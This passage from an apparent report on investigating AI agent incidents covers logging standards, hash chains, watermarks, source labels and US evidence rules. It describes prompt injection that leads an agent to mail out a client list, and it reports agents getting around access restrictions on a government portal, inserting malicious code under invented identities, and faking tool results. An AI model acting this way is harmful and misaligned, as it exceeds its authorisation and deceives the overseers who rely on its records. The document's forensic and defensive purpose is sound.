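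The 2026 amendments postponed these duties. Articles 12, 19 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

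ISO/IEC 24970, a more detailed international standard being developed for AI system logging, may fill some of the gaps in Article 12. European standards bodies are taking part in the project. The 2025 draft describes logging capabilities and a common way of organising information about events, for use with a risk management system. The logs' usefulness would therefore depend partly on the operator's view of the risks. For example, an operator who hadn't thought about planted text might not log the pages the agent reads.

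### The American guidance and its definition of an incident

The main US document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the national standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. One of its ten practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence.

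The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. A footnote gives prompt injection and deliberately backdoored models as examples of instructed actions, so neither counts as the primary cause of a control incident.

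An organisation therefore has to answer the instruction question before it can classify the event. If it did not keep the agent's context, it may be unable to tell whether it had a control incident. An organisation that preferred not to report one could also point to a suspicious web page in the agent's history, and nobody could easily contradict it without the full record.

The definition also works badly when an action has more than one cause. If planted text succeeds only because the model is weak, the guidance counts the result as an instructed action, even though the model's weakness was also a cause. By contrast, the unauthorised installation in the university lab would probably qualify as a control incident, since nobody meant to order it.

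The NSA (2026) press release on the same guidance defines a control incident differently, as one in which agents take significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. An agent that mails out a client list because of planted text has acted outside the user's intent, so the event would count under the press release but not under the guidance. Anyone comparing incident totals from different organisations would need to know which definition each one used.

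NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, identifies further work for NIST, including evidence collection, an update to SP 800-61 (its general guide to responding to computer security incidents), and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, also considers frameworks like SP 800-61 inadequate for AI, partly because it can be impossible to observe why a system made a decision.

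In its workshop slides, NIST lists misuse and malfunction as separate kinds of incident and proposes a workstream on attacks against AI. Separate guidance for attacks would help a security team that already knows it has been attacked. But guidance for an investigator who doesn't yet know the cause should begin with the same instructions in every case, which are to save the context, the files, the memory store and the model version.

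### What organisations actually keep

Evidence about current practice is thin, and much of it comes from companies with something to sell. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, surveyed 300 enterprise leaders in February 2026. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports that only 26% of them were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident. The survey measured confidence and did not test whether respondents could produce the proof. Even a company that could prove an agent's involvement might be unable to show whether the operator, the model or planted text was responsible.

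Stojan also cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It reports that 68% of organisations cannot reliably tell agent activity from human activity in their logs, 43% rely on shared service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents act under a human user's identity. The note was written with AI assistance, has had no formal review and combines vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But if an agent and an employee share an account, a message from that account does not show which of them sent it.

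People who use agents may see even less than the organisations that run them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) covers 30 deployed agents. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Some of the other 18 may not have given users a step-by-step record either, because usage monitoring can be as simple as a count of requests.

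The model's provider may also have a copy of the context, but often only briefly. In 2025, OpenAI's standard policy was to keep developers' inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, or longer if the law or a court required it. Approved customers could choose zero retention. Zero retention protects confidential data, but it leaves the operator's log as the main record, with no provider copy to check it against.

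Thirty days can be too short a time to keep logs. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and obtained non-public files while researching government spending on medicines. This happened on 18 June 2026, but Services Australia, the agency concerned, did not hear of it until 10 September, 84 days later. If the only copy of the context had been in a 30-day log, it would have been deleted almost two months before the agency heard. The Act's six-month minimum would have left time to investigate.

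Britain's AI Security Institute contained an incident within an hour of its monitoring detecting unusual data leaving a test system. An agent under evaluation had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. An investigator who responds that quickly may be able to preserve the whole system, including the memory store, before anything changes.

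### Privacy and storage

A full record of the context also contains other people's private information. An agent that answers e-mail may log the complete text of every message it reads. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *When the Playbook Breaks*, recommend treating such logs as archives of sensitive data, with strict access controls, limited retention and masking where feasible. They point out that a log the company cannot legally keep is of no use to an investigation.

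Masking can destroy evidence, though. If the software replaces every e-mail address with "[address]", the investigator can no longer check whether the stranger's address appeared on a page the agent had read. It is better to replace each address with its own code and use that code every time, so the investigator can still match addresses. A replay would still be unreliable, because the model would be reading different text. An operator who wants to allow replays could keep an encrypted original and give the key to someone outside the team that runs the agent.

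Storage is manageable because much of the text in a simple log is repeated, since the log saves the whole context at every step. Consider a hypothetical task that starts with 10,000 tokens and takes 50 model calls, with each call after the first adding 2,000 tokens to the context. Saving every context in full takes 2.95 million tokens, or about 12 megabytes at four characters per token. Saving repeated text only once reduces this to 108,000 tokens, or less than half a megabyte.

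The software can therefore save each piece of text once and record which pieces it sent in each call, and in what order. For a thousand such tasks a day over six months, this would take about 80 gigabytes, while saving the full contexts would take over 2 terabytes. Long contexts are a poor reason for an operator to keep none of the text. But the shorter format has to be exact, because a missing piece would make every later context that used it incomplete.

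The American cybersecurity agency CISA warns that a connected log source can be useless in an incident if data arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. For example, if the clock on the machine that fetches web pages runs two minutes slow, a page that the agent read a minute after e-mailing the client list would appear to have been read before the e-mail was sent. An investigator might then blame text on that page, which could not have caused the e-mail.

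### When several companies hold the records

An agent's operator, its model provider and the services it uses may each hold part of the record. The Australian portal's access logs, for example, could show requests for files but not the task behind them. Switching between model providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, divides the record further.

Shared identifiers make it easier to join records kept by different companies. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend distributed tracing, in which software passes a unique identifier from one step to the next so that an investigator can put the steps back in order. OpenTelemetry supports this, and its conventions also cover tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to outside services. However, the identifier is useful only if each company stores it with its own records. An attacker is unlikely to do this, and the owner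 of a web page that an agent only reads usually has no reason to.

Without a shared identifier, investigators have to match times, addresses or credentials, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did. That worked partly because both companies still had their logs and were willing to compare them. Companies are less likely to share logs voluntarily when each expects to be blamed on the basis of the other's records.

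Meghnagi and colleagues also propose a minimum set of logs covering prompts, outputs, tool calls, retrieval queries and the identity behind each interaction. This set would be a large improvement on a default trace, but it leaves out several items that an investigator needs to tell whether harmful output came from the operator, the model or injected text. The table compares it with the two most specific standards.

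| Record | OpenTelemetry | EU AI Act, Article 12 | Meghnagi and colleagues' minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context with sources | Text is opt-in, with roles but not original sources | Not specified | Prompts, but not the source of each part |
| Operator and user messages | Text is opt-in | Not specified | Yes, with identity |
| Prompt and file versions | Instructions are opt-in, without an edit history | Only events relevant to substantial modifications | Not listed |
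| Memory reads and writes | If the agent uses logged tools or retrieval | Not specified | Retrieval queries only |
| Tool calls and results | Calls, with contents opt-in | Not specified | Calls |
| Model version and settings | Yes | Not specified | Not listed |
| Times and linking identifiers | Yes | Times of use for remote biometric identification | Recommended separately, as linked traces |

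## Signed records, watermarks and source labels

Even a complete log is only as reliable as the software and people that wrote it. Hash chains and signatures make records harder to alter or forge, and a watermark can show which company's model produced a text. Source labels record, while the agent is running, which inputs an action could have depended on.

### What a hash chain protects

A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different code. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it:

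$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ means joining the two pieces. The table shows a three-entry log for the mailed client list, with invented codes cut to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent fetched a web page | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Operator: "Send the client list to J. Smith" | 7c1e | a94b |
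| 3 | Agent sent the e-mail | a94b | 03d8 |

Suppose the operator later changes the second entry to "Summarise the client list". Its code changes too, say to 5f20. The third entry still gives a94b as the previous code, so anyone who checks the chain finds a mismatch.

An operator who controls the whole file can recalculate the third entry too. The new chain is consistent, but it no longer ends in 03d8, so someone who had kept that code would notice. This is why *aiAuthZ* (2026), a permission system for agents, and *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a similar design for robots, provide for storing the latest code with an outside service. The time between these copies determines how much of the recent record an operator could rewrite unnoticed.

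Hash chains can also be compatible with privacy rules. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of the private text rather than the text, so the operator can destroy the text without breaking the chain. After that, an investigator can still confirm that an event took place but can no longer read the text or use it in a replay.

### Missing and false entries

If the software had never recorded the operator's message, the log would show the e-mail directly after the web page and still pass every check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

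In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent aider and then made the software write false records. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Logs can have gaps even when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, the software rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and nothing in the logs showed the gaps.

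Readers are not good at spotting altered logs either. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the logs that Dai and colleagues had altered and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Majority verdicts from groups of three people were less accurate, with 37% of altered logs identified and 10% of unaltered ones wrongly flagged.

A second log, written by something other than the agent's own software, works much better. The researchers' test environment separately logged what passed between that software and the model. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations in another set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

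The agent must also not be able to edit the second log. An agent that can change files may be able to change its own log, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had faked some of their tool results. A better place to keep the second log is a mail gateway that every outgoing e-mail must pass through.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which the gateway shows four e-mails from an agent's account and the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person using the same account may have sent it, so even two logs do not always identify the sender.

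An operator who runs both the agent and the gateway could doctor both logs. The model provider's stored copy of the calls is more independent. In Dai and colleagues' GPT-5.5 runs, it matched the second log exactly for every call. But this check is possible only while the provider still has its copy.

### Signed text and signed requests

A digital signature is a code that the signer calculates from the content using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with that private key and that the content hasn't changed since.

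The main standard for signing media is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to a file to describe where it came from and what was done to it. This is harder with plain text, which has no separate place for metadata. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) describes how C2PA uses 256 invisible Unicode characters, one for each possible value of a byte, to hide the manifest in the text.

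According to the documentation for *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 of the C2PA standard also allows a visible block in a comment or file header, or a manifest in a web page's code. The invisible Unicode characters can survive copying and pasting, but a program that strips unusual characters would delete them, so a missing manifest is weak evidence about a text's origin.

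The agent's software can also sign its requests to websites. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a draft method for this, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), in which a request header gives the location of the sender's public key. The draft replaced an individual proposal, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), in August. By September it was an IETF working-group document but not yet a standard. If the Australian government portal had required such signatures, its logs could have shown whose agent was requesting the files.

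A second IETF draft, AIMS, covers permissions. Zhao examined the September 2026 version. In AIMS, a separate authorisation server issues each permission, and clicking "confirm" in the agent's chat window does not count as one. Zhao recommends tying each permission to the exact recipient and attachment. But the minimum log AIMS requires includes the requested action without details such as the recipient, so a compliant log might not show where an e-mail went.

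A signature ties a message to whoever controls the key, which is useful if the operator denies that the agent was theirs. It does not show why the agent sent the message. If a planted page tells an agent to mail out a client list, the agent's software signs the request just as it would if the operator had ordered it. Someone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures.

A signed permission from a person is better evidence because it shows that someone's account approved the specific recipient and attachment. But planted text may have led the agent to ask for the permission, and the person may have approved the request without reading it carefully.

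### How a text watermark works

Google uses SynthID-Text in its Gemini models, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The model sets the probability of each possible next token as usual. The software then draws several candidates according to those probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, a secret key and the few preceding tokens give each candidate a random-looking score, and the candidate with the higher score wins. The software settles ties at random.

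A simplified version has one round, two candidates and scores of 0 or 1. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50%. Half the time, the software draws the same word twice, and the winner's average score is 0.5. The other half of the time, it draws both words. At least one of them scores 1 three times in four, so the winner's average score is 0.75. The overall average is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for text written without the key.

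Someone with the key can recalculate the scores and test whether their average is too high to be chance:

$$z = 2\sqrt{T}\,(\bar{g} - 0.5)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $\bar{g}$ is their average score, and $z$ is how many standard deviations that average is above chance. With an average of 0.625, 20 tokens give a $z$ of 1.1, which unmarked text would reach about 13% of the time. With 400 tokens, $z$ is 5, which unmarked text would reach about once in 3.5 million times. The real system runs more rounds and so needs less text, but short passages are still hard to identify.

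The watermark also works only where the model could have chosen a different word. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which "Mathematica" is the only right word, so the watermark has no choice to influence. Code usually carries less of the watermark for the same reason, and a command that deletes a database would probably carry none.

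### Editing and errors

In the published version, each score depends on the four preceding tokens, so changing one token also spoils the scores of the next four. In the simplified example, changing every tenth token would spoil half the scores and reduce $z$ for the 400-token text from 5 to 2.5.

Watermarks often remain detectable after light editing. *ByteMark* (2026) reports that SynthID's AUROC stayed at 0.998 or higher after random deletion or insertion of about 15% of the words. But AUROC measures how well the scores separate watermarked from human text across all thresholds, so a detector that keeps the threshold it used for unedited text could still miss many edited watermarked texts.

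Paraphrasing makes watermarks much harder to detect. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) cites an earlier study in which SynthID's detection rate fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. When Tamim and Khan tested an open-source version of SynthID, they could no longer detect the watermark in 58 of 59 paraphrases of texts that had a detectable one.

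Their detector also missed 24 of 30 unedited watermarked texts and wrongly flagged 10 of 184 paraphrases of human writing. The misses may be due more to the detector's settings than to the watermark. The detector required a score above 0.53 regardless of text length, and it rated most of the watermarked texts as uncertain. These were not Google's production settings, so the error rates may not apply to Gemini or Claude.

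### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply and that earlier output needs no mark.

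The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code on how to comply. Anthropic, which is applying its watermark worldwide, reports that the code has about 190 signatories. Timewell (2026) reports that OpenAI announced text watermarking for ChatGPT and Codex in the EU on 5 October.

Watermark coverage still has gaps. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, output from six older models may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes settings such as temperature. An operator who runs an open model on their own machine can leave the watermark out.

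Anthropic offers the detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, police, journalists and independent researchers, so someone in Shambaugh's position might have to ask one of them to run the test. Each company has its own key, so a negative result from Anthropic's detector would not rule out a different company's model.

If a test finds a watermark, it can help an investigator choose which company's model to re-run, which would have been useful in the MJ Rathbun case. But the watermark contains no information about the user or the prompt, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't be used to distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. In the mailed client list case, a watermark in the covering note would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, as would a detector's flag.

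### Labelling data by source

Source labels come from an older security technique called information-flow control. The software attaches a label to each piece of data when it enters the system, and anything made from that data inherits the label. In FIDES, a Microsoft design, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, mainly use two labels, trusted and untrusted, but they also describe labels that list everyone who could have contributed. If $z$ is made from $x$ and $y$, its label is

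$$\ell_z = \ell_x \cup \ell_y$$

so an e-mail composed from a user's message and a web page carries both sources.

Source labels are hard to track through a language model because the software can't determine which parts of the context the model used, so it has to treat all of them as used. Once an agent has read one web page, every later action would carry the label "web page", even if the operator had ordered it. The label would not help an investigator determine whether the operator or the page caused the action.

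FIDES and CaMeL, an earlier design, avoid this by replacing untrusted text with a placeholder, such as "result 1", before it reaches the model that plans the agent's actions. A second model, which has no tools, can read the hidden text and extract what the plan needs. In CaMeL, the planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that an interpreter tracks which values depend on which others and checks the rules at each tool call.

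Suppose a user asks such an agent to send the client list to the firm's accountant, whose address is on the accountant's website. The program fetches the page, has the second model find the address, and sends the list there. The labels on the final step would be:

| Part of the action | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Decision to send the list | User's request |
| Attachment | Operator's files |
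| Recipient's address | Web page |

If the rules require a trusted recipient, the software blocks the e-mail or asks a person to approve it. If they don't, the e-mail goes out, but an investigator can later see that the user asked to send it and that the address came from the page. The label doesn't show whether an attacker planted the address or the accountant's site was out of date.

The planning model had also written the program before the agent fetched the page, so text on the page could change the address but could not add a second e-mail. If the agent had sent a second e-mail that nobody requested, the investigator could largely rule out the page and focus on the planning model and its instructions. FIDES is more flexible because its planning model can choose to read the hidden text, but any actions it takes afterward carry the untrusted label.

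### What labels can miss

Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages and the system prompt are trustworthy. If strangers' posts had got into SOUL.md, as MJ Rathbun's operator suspected, the software would label those lines as the operator's. A trusted label also can't distinguish an operator's order from a model's mistake, since both can occur without any untrusted text.

FIDES tracks data that passes directly into an action, but not every indirect influence. For example, its planning model may receive only a "yes" or "no" extracted from an e-mail, and that answer may determine whether it creates a calendar event. FIDES can be set to allow this because one yes-or-no answer is unlikely to contain an attack. The e-mail's author has still influenced what the agent does, so an investigator would want the log to record that influence even when the rules allow the action.

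### The cost in completed tasks

The restrictions also stop agents from doing some legitimate work. Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The table gives the percentage completed when nobody was attacking the agent.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
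| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Task completion, weighted by the number of tasks of each kind, falls from about 82% for the ordinary agent to 52% for FIDES. But the researchers counted no successful attacks on FIDES with its rules in force, compared with 152 on the ordinary agent. Many banking tasks failed because they required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid.

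A better model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, so current ones may do better. However, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the loss grows with the number of tool calls in a task.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to labelled agents. In practice, people often have to approve an ordinary agent's important actions, but the tests credit the agent with those actions without counting the approvals, and they allow the labelled agent no approvals. The objection is reasonable, although several of the researchers also worked on FIDES. Their improved version completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than FIDES did.

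An operator who wants labels only for later investigation could record them without blocking anything. Tasks would then no longer fail because of the blocking rules, but some would still fail because the planning model can't see the text. Even without its rules, FIDES completed only 50% to 65% of the tasks in each category.

### Labels between sessions

Agents that keep memories need to save the source labels with them. If an agent copies a sentence from a web page into its notes without the label, the software may treat the sentence as trusted in the next session. This is worse than having no label, because an investigator would then wrongly rule out the web page. The memory store in Ahad and colleagues' planted-policy experiment kept no source labels.

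*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) found that losing source information was the sharpest systematic failure in the memory systems it tested. The losses grew as the systems compressed their memories more, presumably because a summary keeps a note's content but omits its source. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a tool that saves source labels with the notes and restores them in a later session. In its example, the agent stores a document on day 1 and uses it in a report on day 4.

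### Evidence about the instruction

Source labels are the only one of these four techniques that gives direct evidence of whose instruction the agent was following. A hash chain can protect a recorded order to the agent from later changes, but the order itself is the evidence, and the chain would protect a record of a planted page equally well. The agent's request would carry the same signature, and the covering note the same watermark, whoever wanted the client list sent.

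If the label on the decision to send the list named only the user's request as a source, the investigator could largely rule out the web page, provided that the labels had survived in memory and that neither the agent nor the operator could tamper with the software that wrote them.

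## What courts and regulators can accept

A replay or a source label may convince an investigator but carry little weight in court. The judge first decides whether each piece of evidence is admissible. The judge or jury then decides whether the admitted evidence meets the standard of proof, which depends on the kind of case.

### How sure a court has to be

In an American civil case, the claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely to be true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts do not attach a number to reasonable doubt, but a simple model shows why it has to be well above 50%. Let $p$ be the probability that an accusation is true, $a$ the cost of wrongly upholding it and $b$ the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Upholding it is the better choice when $(1-p)a < pb$, which is the same as

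$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If blaming an innocent party and clearing a guilty one are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means the second error is ten times as bad as the first, the threshold is 91%.

If the evidence makes it 75% likely that an operator ordered a defamatory article, a civil claimant who had to prove the order would succeed on that point. A prosecutor would fail, because one in four operators in the same position would be innocent.

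In the MJ Rathbun case, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that nobody had ordered or approved the article. On those odds, a claim that required proof that the operator ordered the article would fail even in a civil court. A claim that the operator had carelessly left the agent unsupervised might still succeed, because it would not require that proof.

The same arithmetic applies to injected text. In the case of the mailed client list, finding the stranger's address on a page the agent had read raised the probability of injection from the base rate for past incidents to 49%, just short of the civil standard. That evidence had a likelihood ratio of 30, and reaching odds of 10 to 1 would take a ratio of 310.

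Courts are also reluctant to decide cases on base rates alone. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. A spectator picked at random is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher, but few people think the organisers should win a case against that spectator on that figure alone. A catalogue of past agent incidents has the same weakness. A replay of the agent's own context is better evidence because it concerns the incident in dispute.

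Regulators can often act on less evidence than courts need. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the duty to report a serious incident will begin once a causal link to the AI system is reasonably likely.

### Expert methods under Rule 702

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in U.S. federal courts. The side offering an expert must show that the testimony will help the court, rests on enough facts, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that a 2023 amendment added the more-likely-than-not standard to the rule's text. Before then, many courts had been letting juries weigh reliability instead of treating it as a condition of admission.

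In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested an expert's method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use and how widely specialists accept it. The testimony must also bear on something in dispute.

AI detectors have published error rates, but their results are often irrelevant to the dispute. If the question is whether an operator ordered a post, a judge could reasonably exclude a detector's finding that a model wrote it. The finding would matter if the operator claimed that a stranger had typed the post by hand, but the expert would still need error rates for the detector version used, measured on texts similar to the post.

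Stylometry, which identifies writers from measurable habits such as spelling and word choice, has a longer history in court. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal judge in New Jersey let an FBI analyst describe similarities between disputed documents and the defendant's known writing, but barred the analyst from testifying that the defendant had written them, partly because the method had no known error rate.

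A judge who followed that ruling might let an expert point out spelling mistakes in both SOUL.md and the statement from MJ Rathbun's operator, but leave the jury to decide who wrote the file. Even if the expert could give an error rate measured on human writers, it might not apply when an agent can edit the file or copy a person's writing habits.

Replay probably has the best chance of being admitted under Rule 702, because the other side can repeat the test and the expert can calculate a margin of error for the incident itself. In the invented example with 40 harmful replays in 100, the probability that the planted page made the difference is at least 88%. That is more than enough for a civil claim but slightly below the 91% threshold. The expert would still have to show that the replays used the original model and context, and a judge might hesitate to accept such a new method.

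Context attribution is harder to defend as proof than a replay, because it ranks some passage first even when no passage caused the harmful output. An expert could more safely use the ranking to choose which passages to test in a replay, then rely on the replay's result in court.

Automated judges that read logs are weaker still. Even ReCast's answer for an unfamiliar log would more often be wrong than right.

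### Getting a log admitted

A party offering a log must also authenticate it, which means showing that the log is what the party claims it is. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the log genuine. The statement from MJ Rathbun's operator appeared on the agent's blog, so it could probably be authenticated as the words of someone who controlled the agent's accounts, but that would not prove that the operator's denial is true.

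Two other provisions let a qualified person authenticate electronic records with a written certificate instead of live testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by a system that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which the person usually verifies by comparing hash codes.

Neither certificate guarantees that the log is complete or accurate. An exact copy of one of the logs that Dai and colleagues falsified would meet Rule 902(14) and reproduce every false entry. Furman points out that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but does not assure reliability, so the other side can still argue that the information is wrong. It would have good reason to do so if the only certificate came from the operator's own engineer.

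An operator who blames planted text also needs more than evidence that attackers sometimes plant it. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, which the defence had not connected to the messages in the case. A demonstration of prompt injection on another agent could meet the same objection, but a copy of the page this agent read would not.

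### AI conclusions offered without an expert

Rule 702 clearly applies when a human expert relies on an AI tool, but it may not apply when an employee runs the tool and prints the answer. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. It would cover a detector's score or a language model's assessment of a log. It should not cover the harmful e-mail itself, because a party offers the e-mail as the act in dispute, not as an expert opinion.

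The proposal is still a draft. Public comment closed in February 2026. In May the advisory committee revised it but declined to send it forward, and the committee above it did the same in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years from taking effect, or mid-2029 at the earliest. The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October to ask whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

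The argument for waiting is that the problem may be rare. A witness in U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) reported finding no case in which anyone had tried to offer a generative model's conclusions as evidence without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already offer AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. These accounts could both be right, because the committee is also concerned with older kinds of AI, such as facial recognition.

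The revised draft is still a useful guide to what a cautious judge might ask. It would normally require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a party could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. In its note, the committee tells judges to consider whether someone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output. A party would struggle to show validation in similar circumstances for an automated verdict on a log that may contain planted text, because the usual benchmarks leave such text out.

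Another draft rule, 901(c), covers evidence that may have been fabricated with generative AI. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find fabrication. The party offering the disputed evidence would then have to show that it was more likely genuine than not. The current wording would apply this higher standard to a fake web page that a model had written into a log, but not to one that an operator had typed by hand.

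An employee might testify about the agent's own explanation, for example that the agent attributed the mailing to a web page. In an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin finds no federal rule that squarely prevents such testimony. He proposes treating AI statements as hearsay, as courts already do when a witness repeats what another person said. Courts would then exclude some of these statements and admit others.

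The advisory committee doubts that the hearsay rule suits AI, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's proposal seems sensible for agents, because their accounts of harmful sessions often leave out the harm. Hearsay law also restricts a statement only when a party offers it to prove that its assertion is true, so a court could exclude the agent's explanation of the mailing and still admit the covering note as part of the act.

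### How a provider's logs reached a New York court

Often the company that holds the records does not want to hand them over. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other news publishers later brought their own cases. The dispute is about copyright, but the publishers wanted the kind of record an agent investigation needs: the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them.

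In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused a request that OpenAI be ordered to preserve everything. Her order of 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, directed OpenAI to preserve and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete.

OpenAI formally objected to the order to preserve user data in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), calling it sweeping, unprecedented and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

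OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement that the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, conclude that courts will not accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient excuse for deleting evidence. They advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products.

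On 5 January 2026, Stein upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million de-identified chats. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the publishers instead, but the court rejected this. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Someone investigating an agent would similarly need logs from before the provider or operator changed anything.

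The two sides still disagree about what the sample can prove. News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged in a July motion for sanctions that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of conversations, continued deleting after the May 2025 order, and redacted the sample so heavily that it was unusable. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample.

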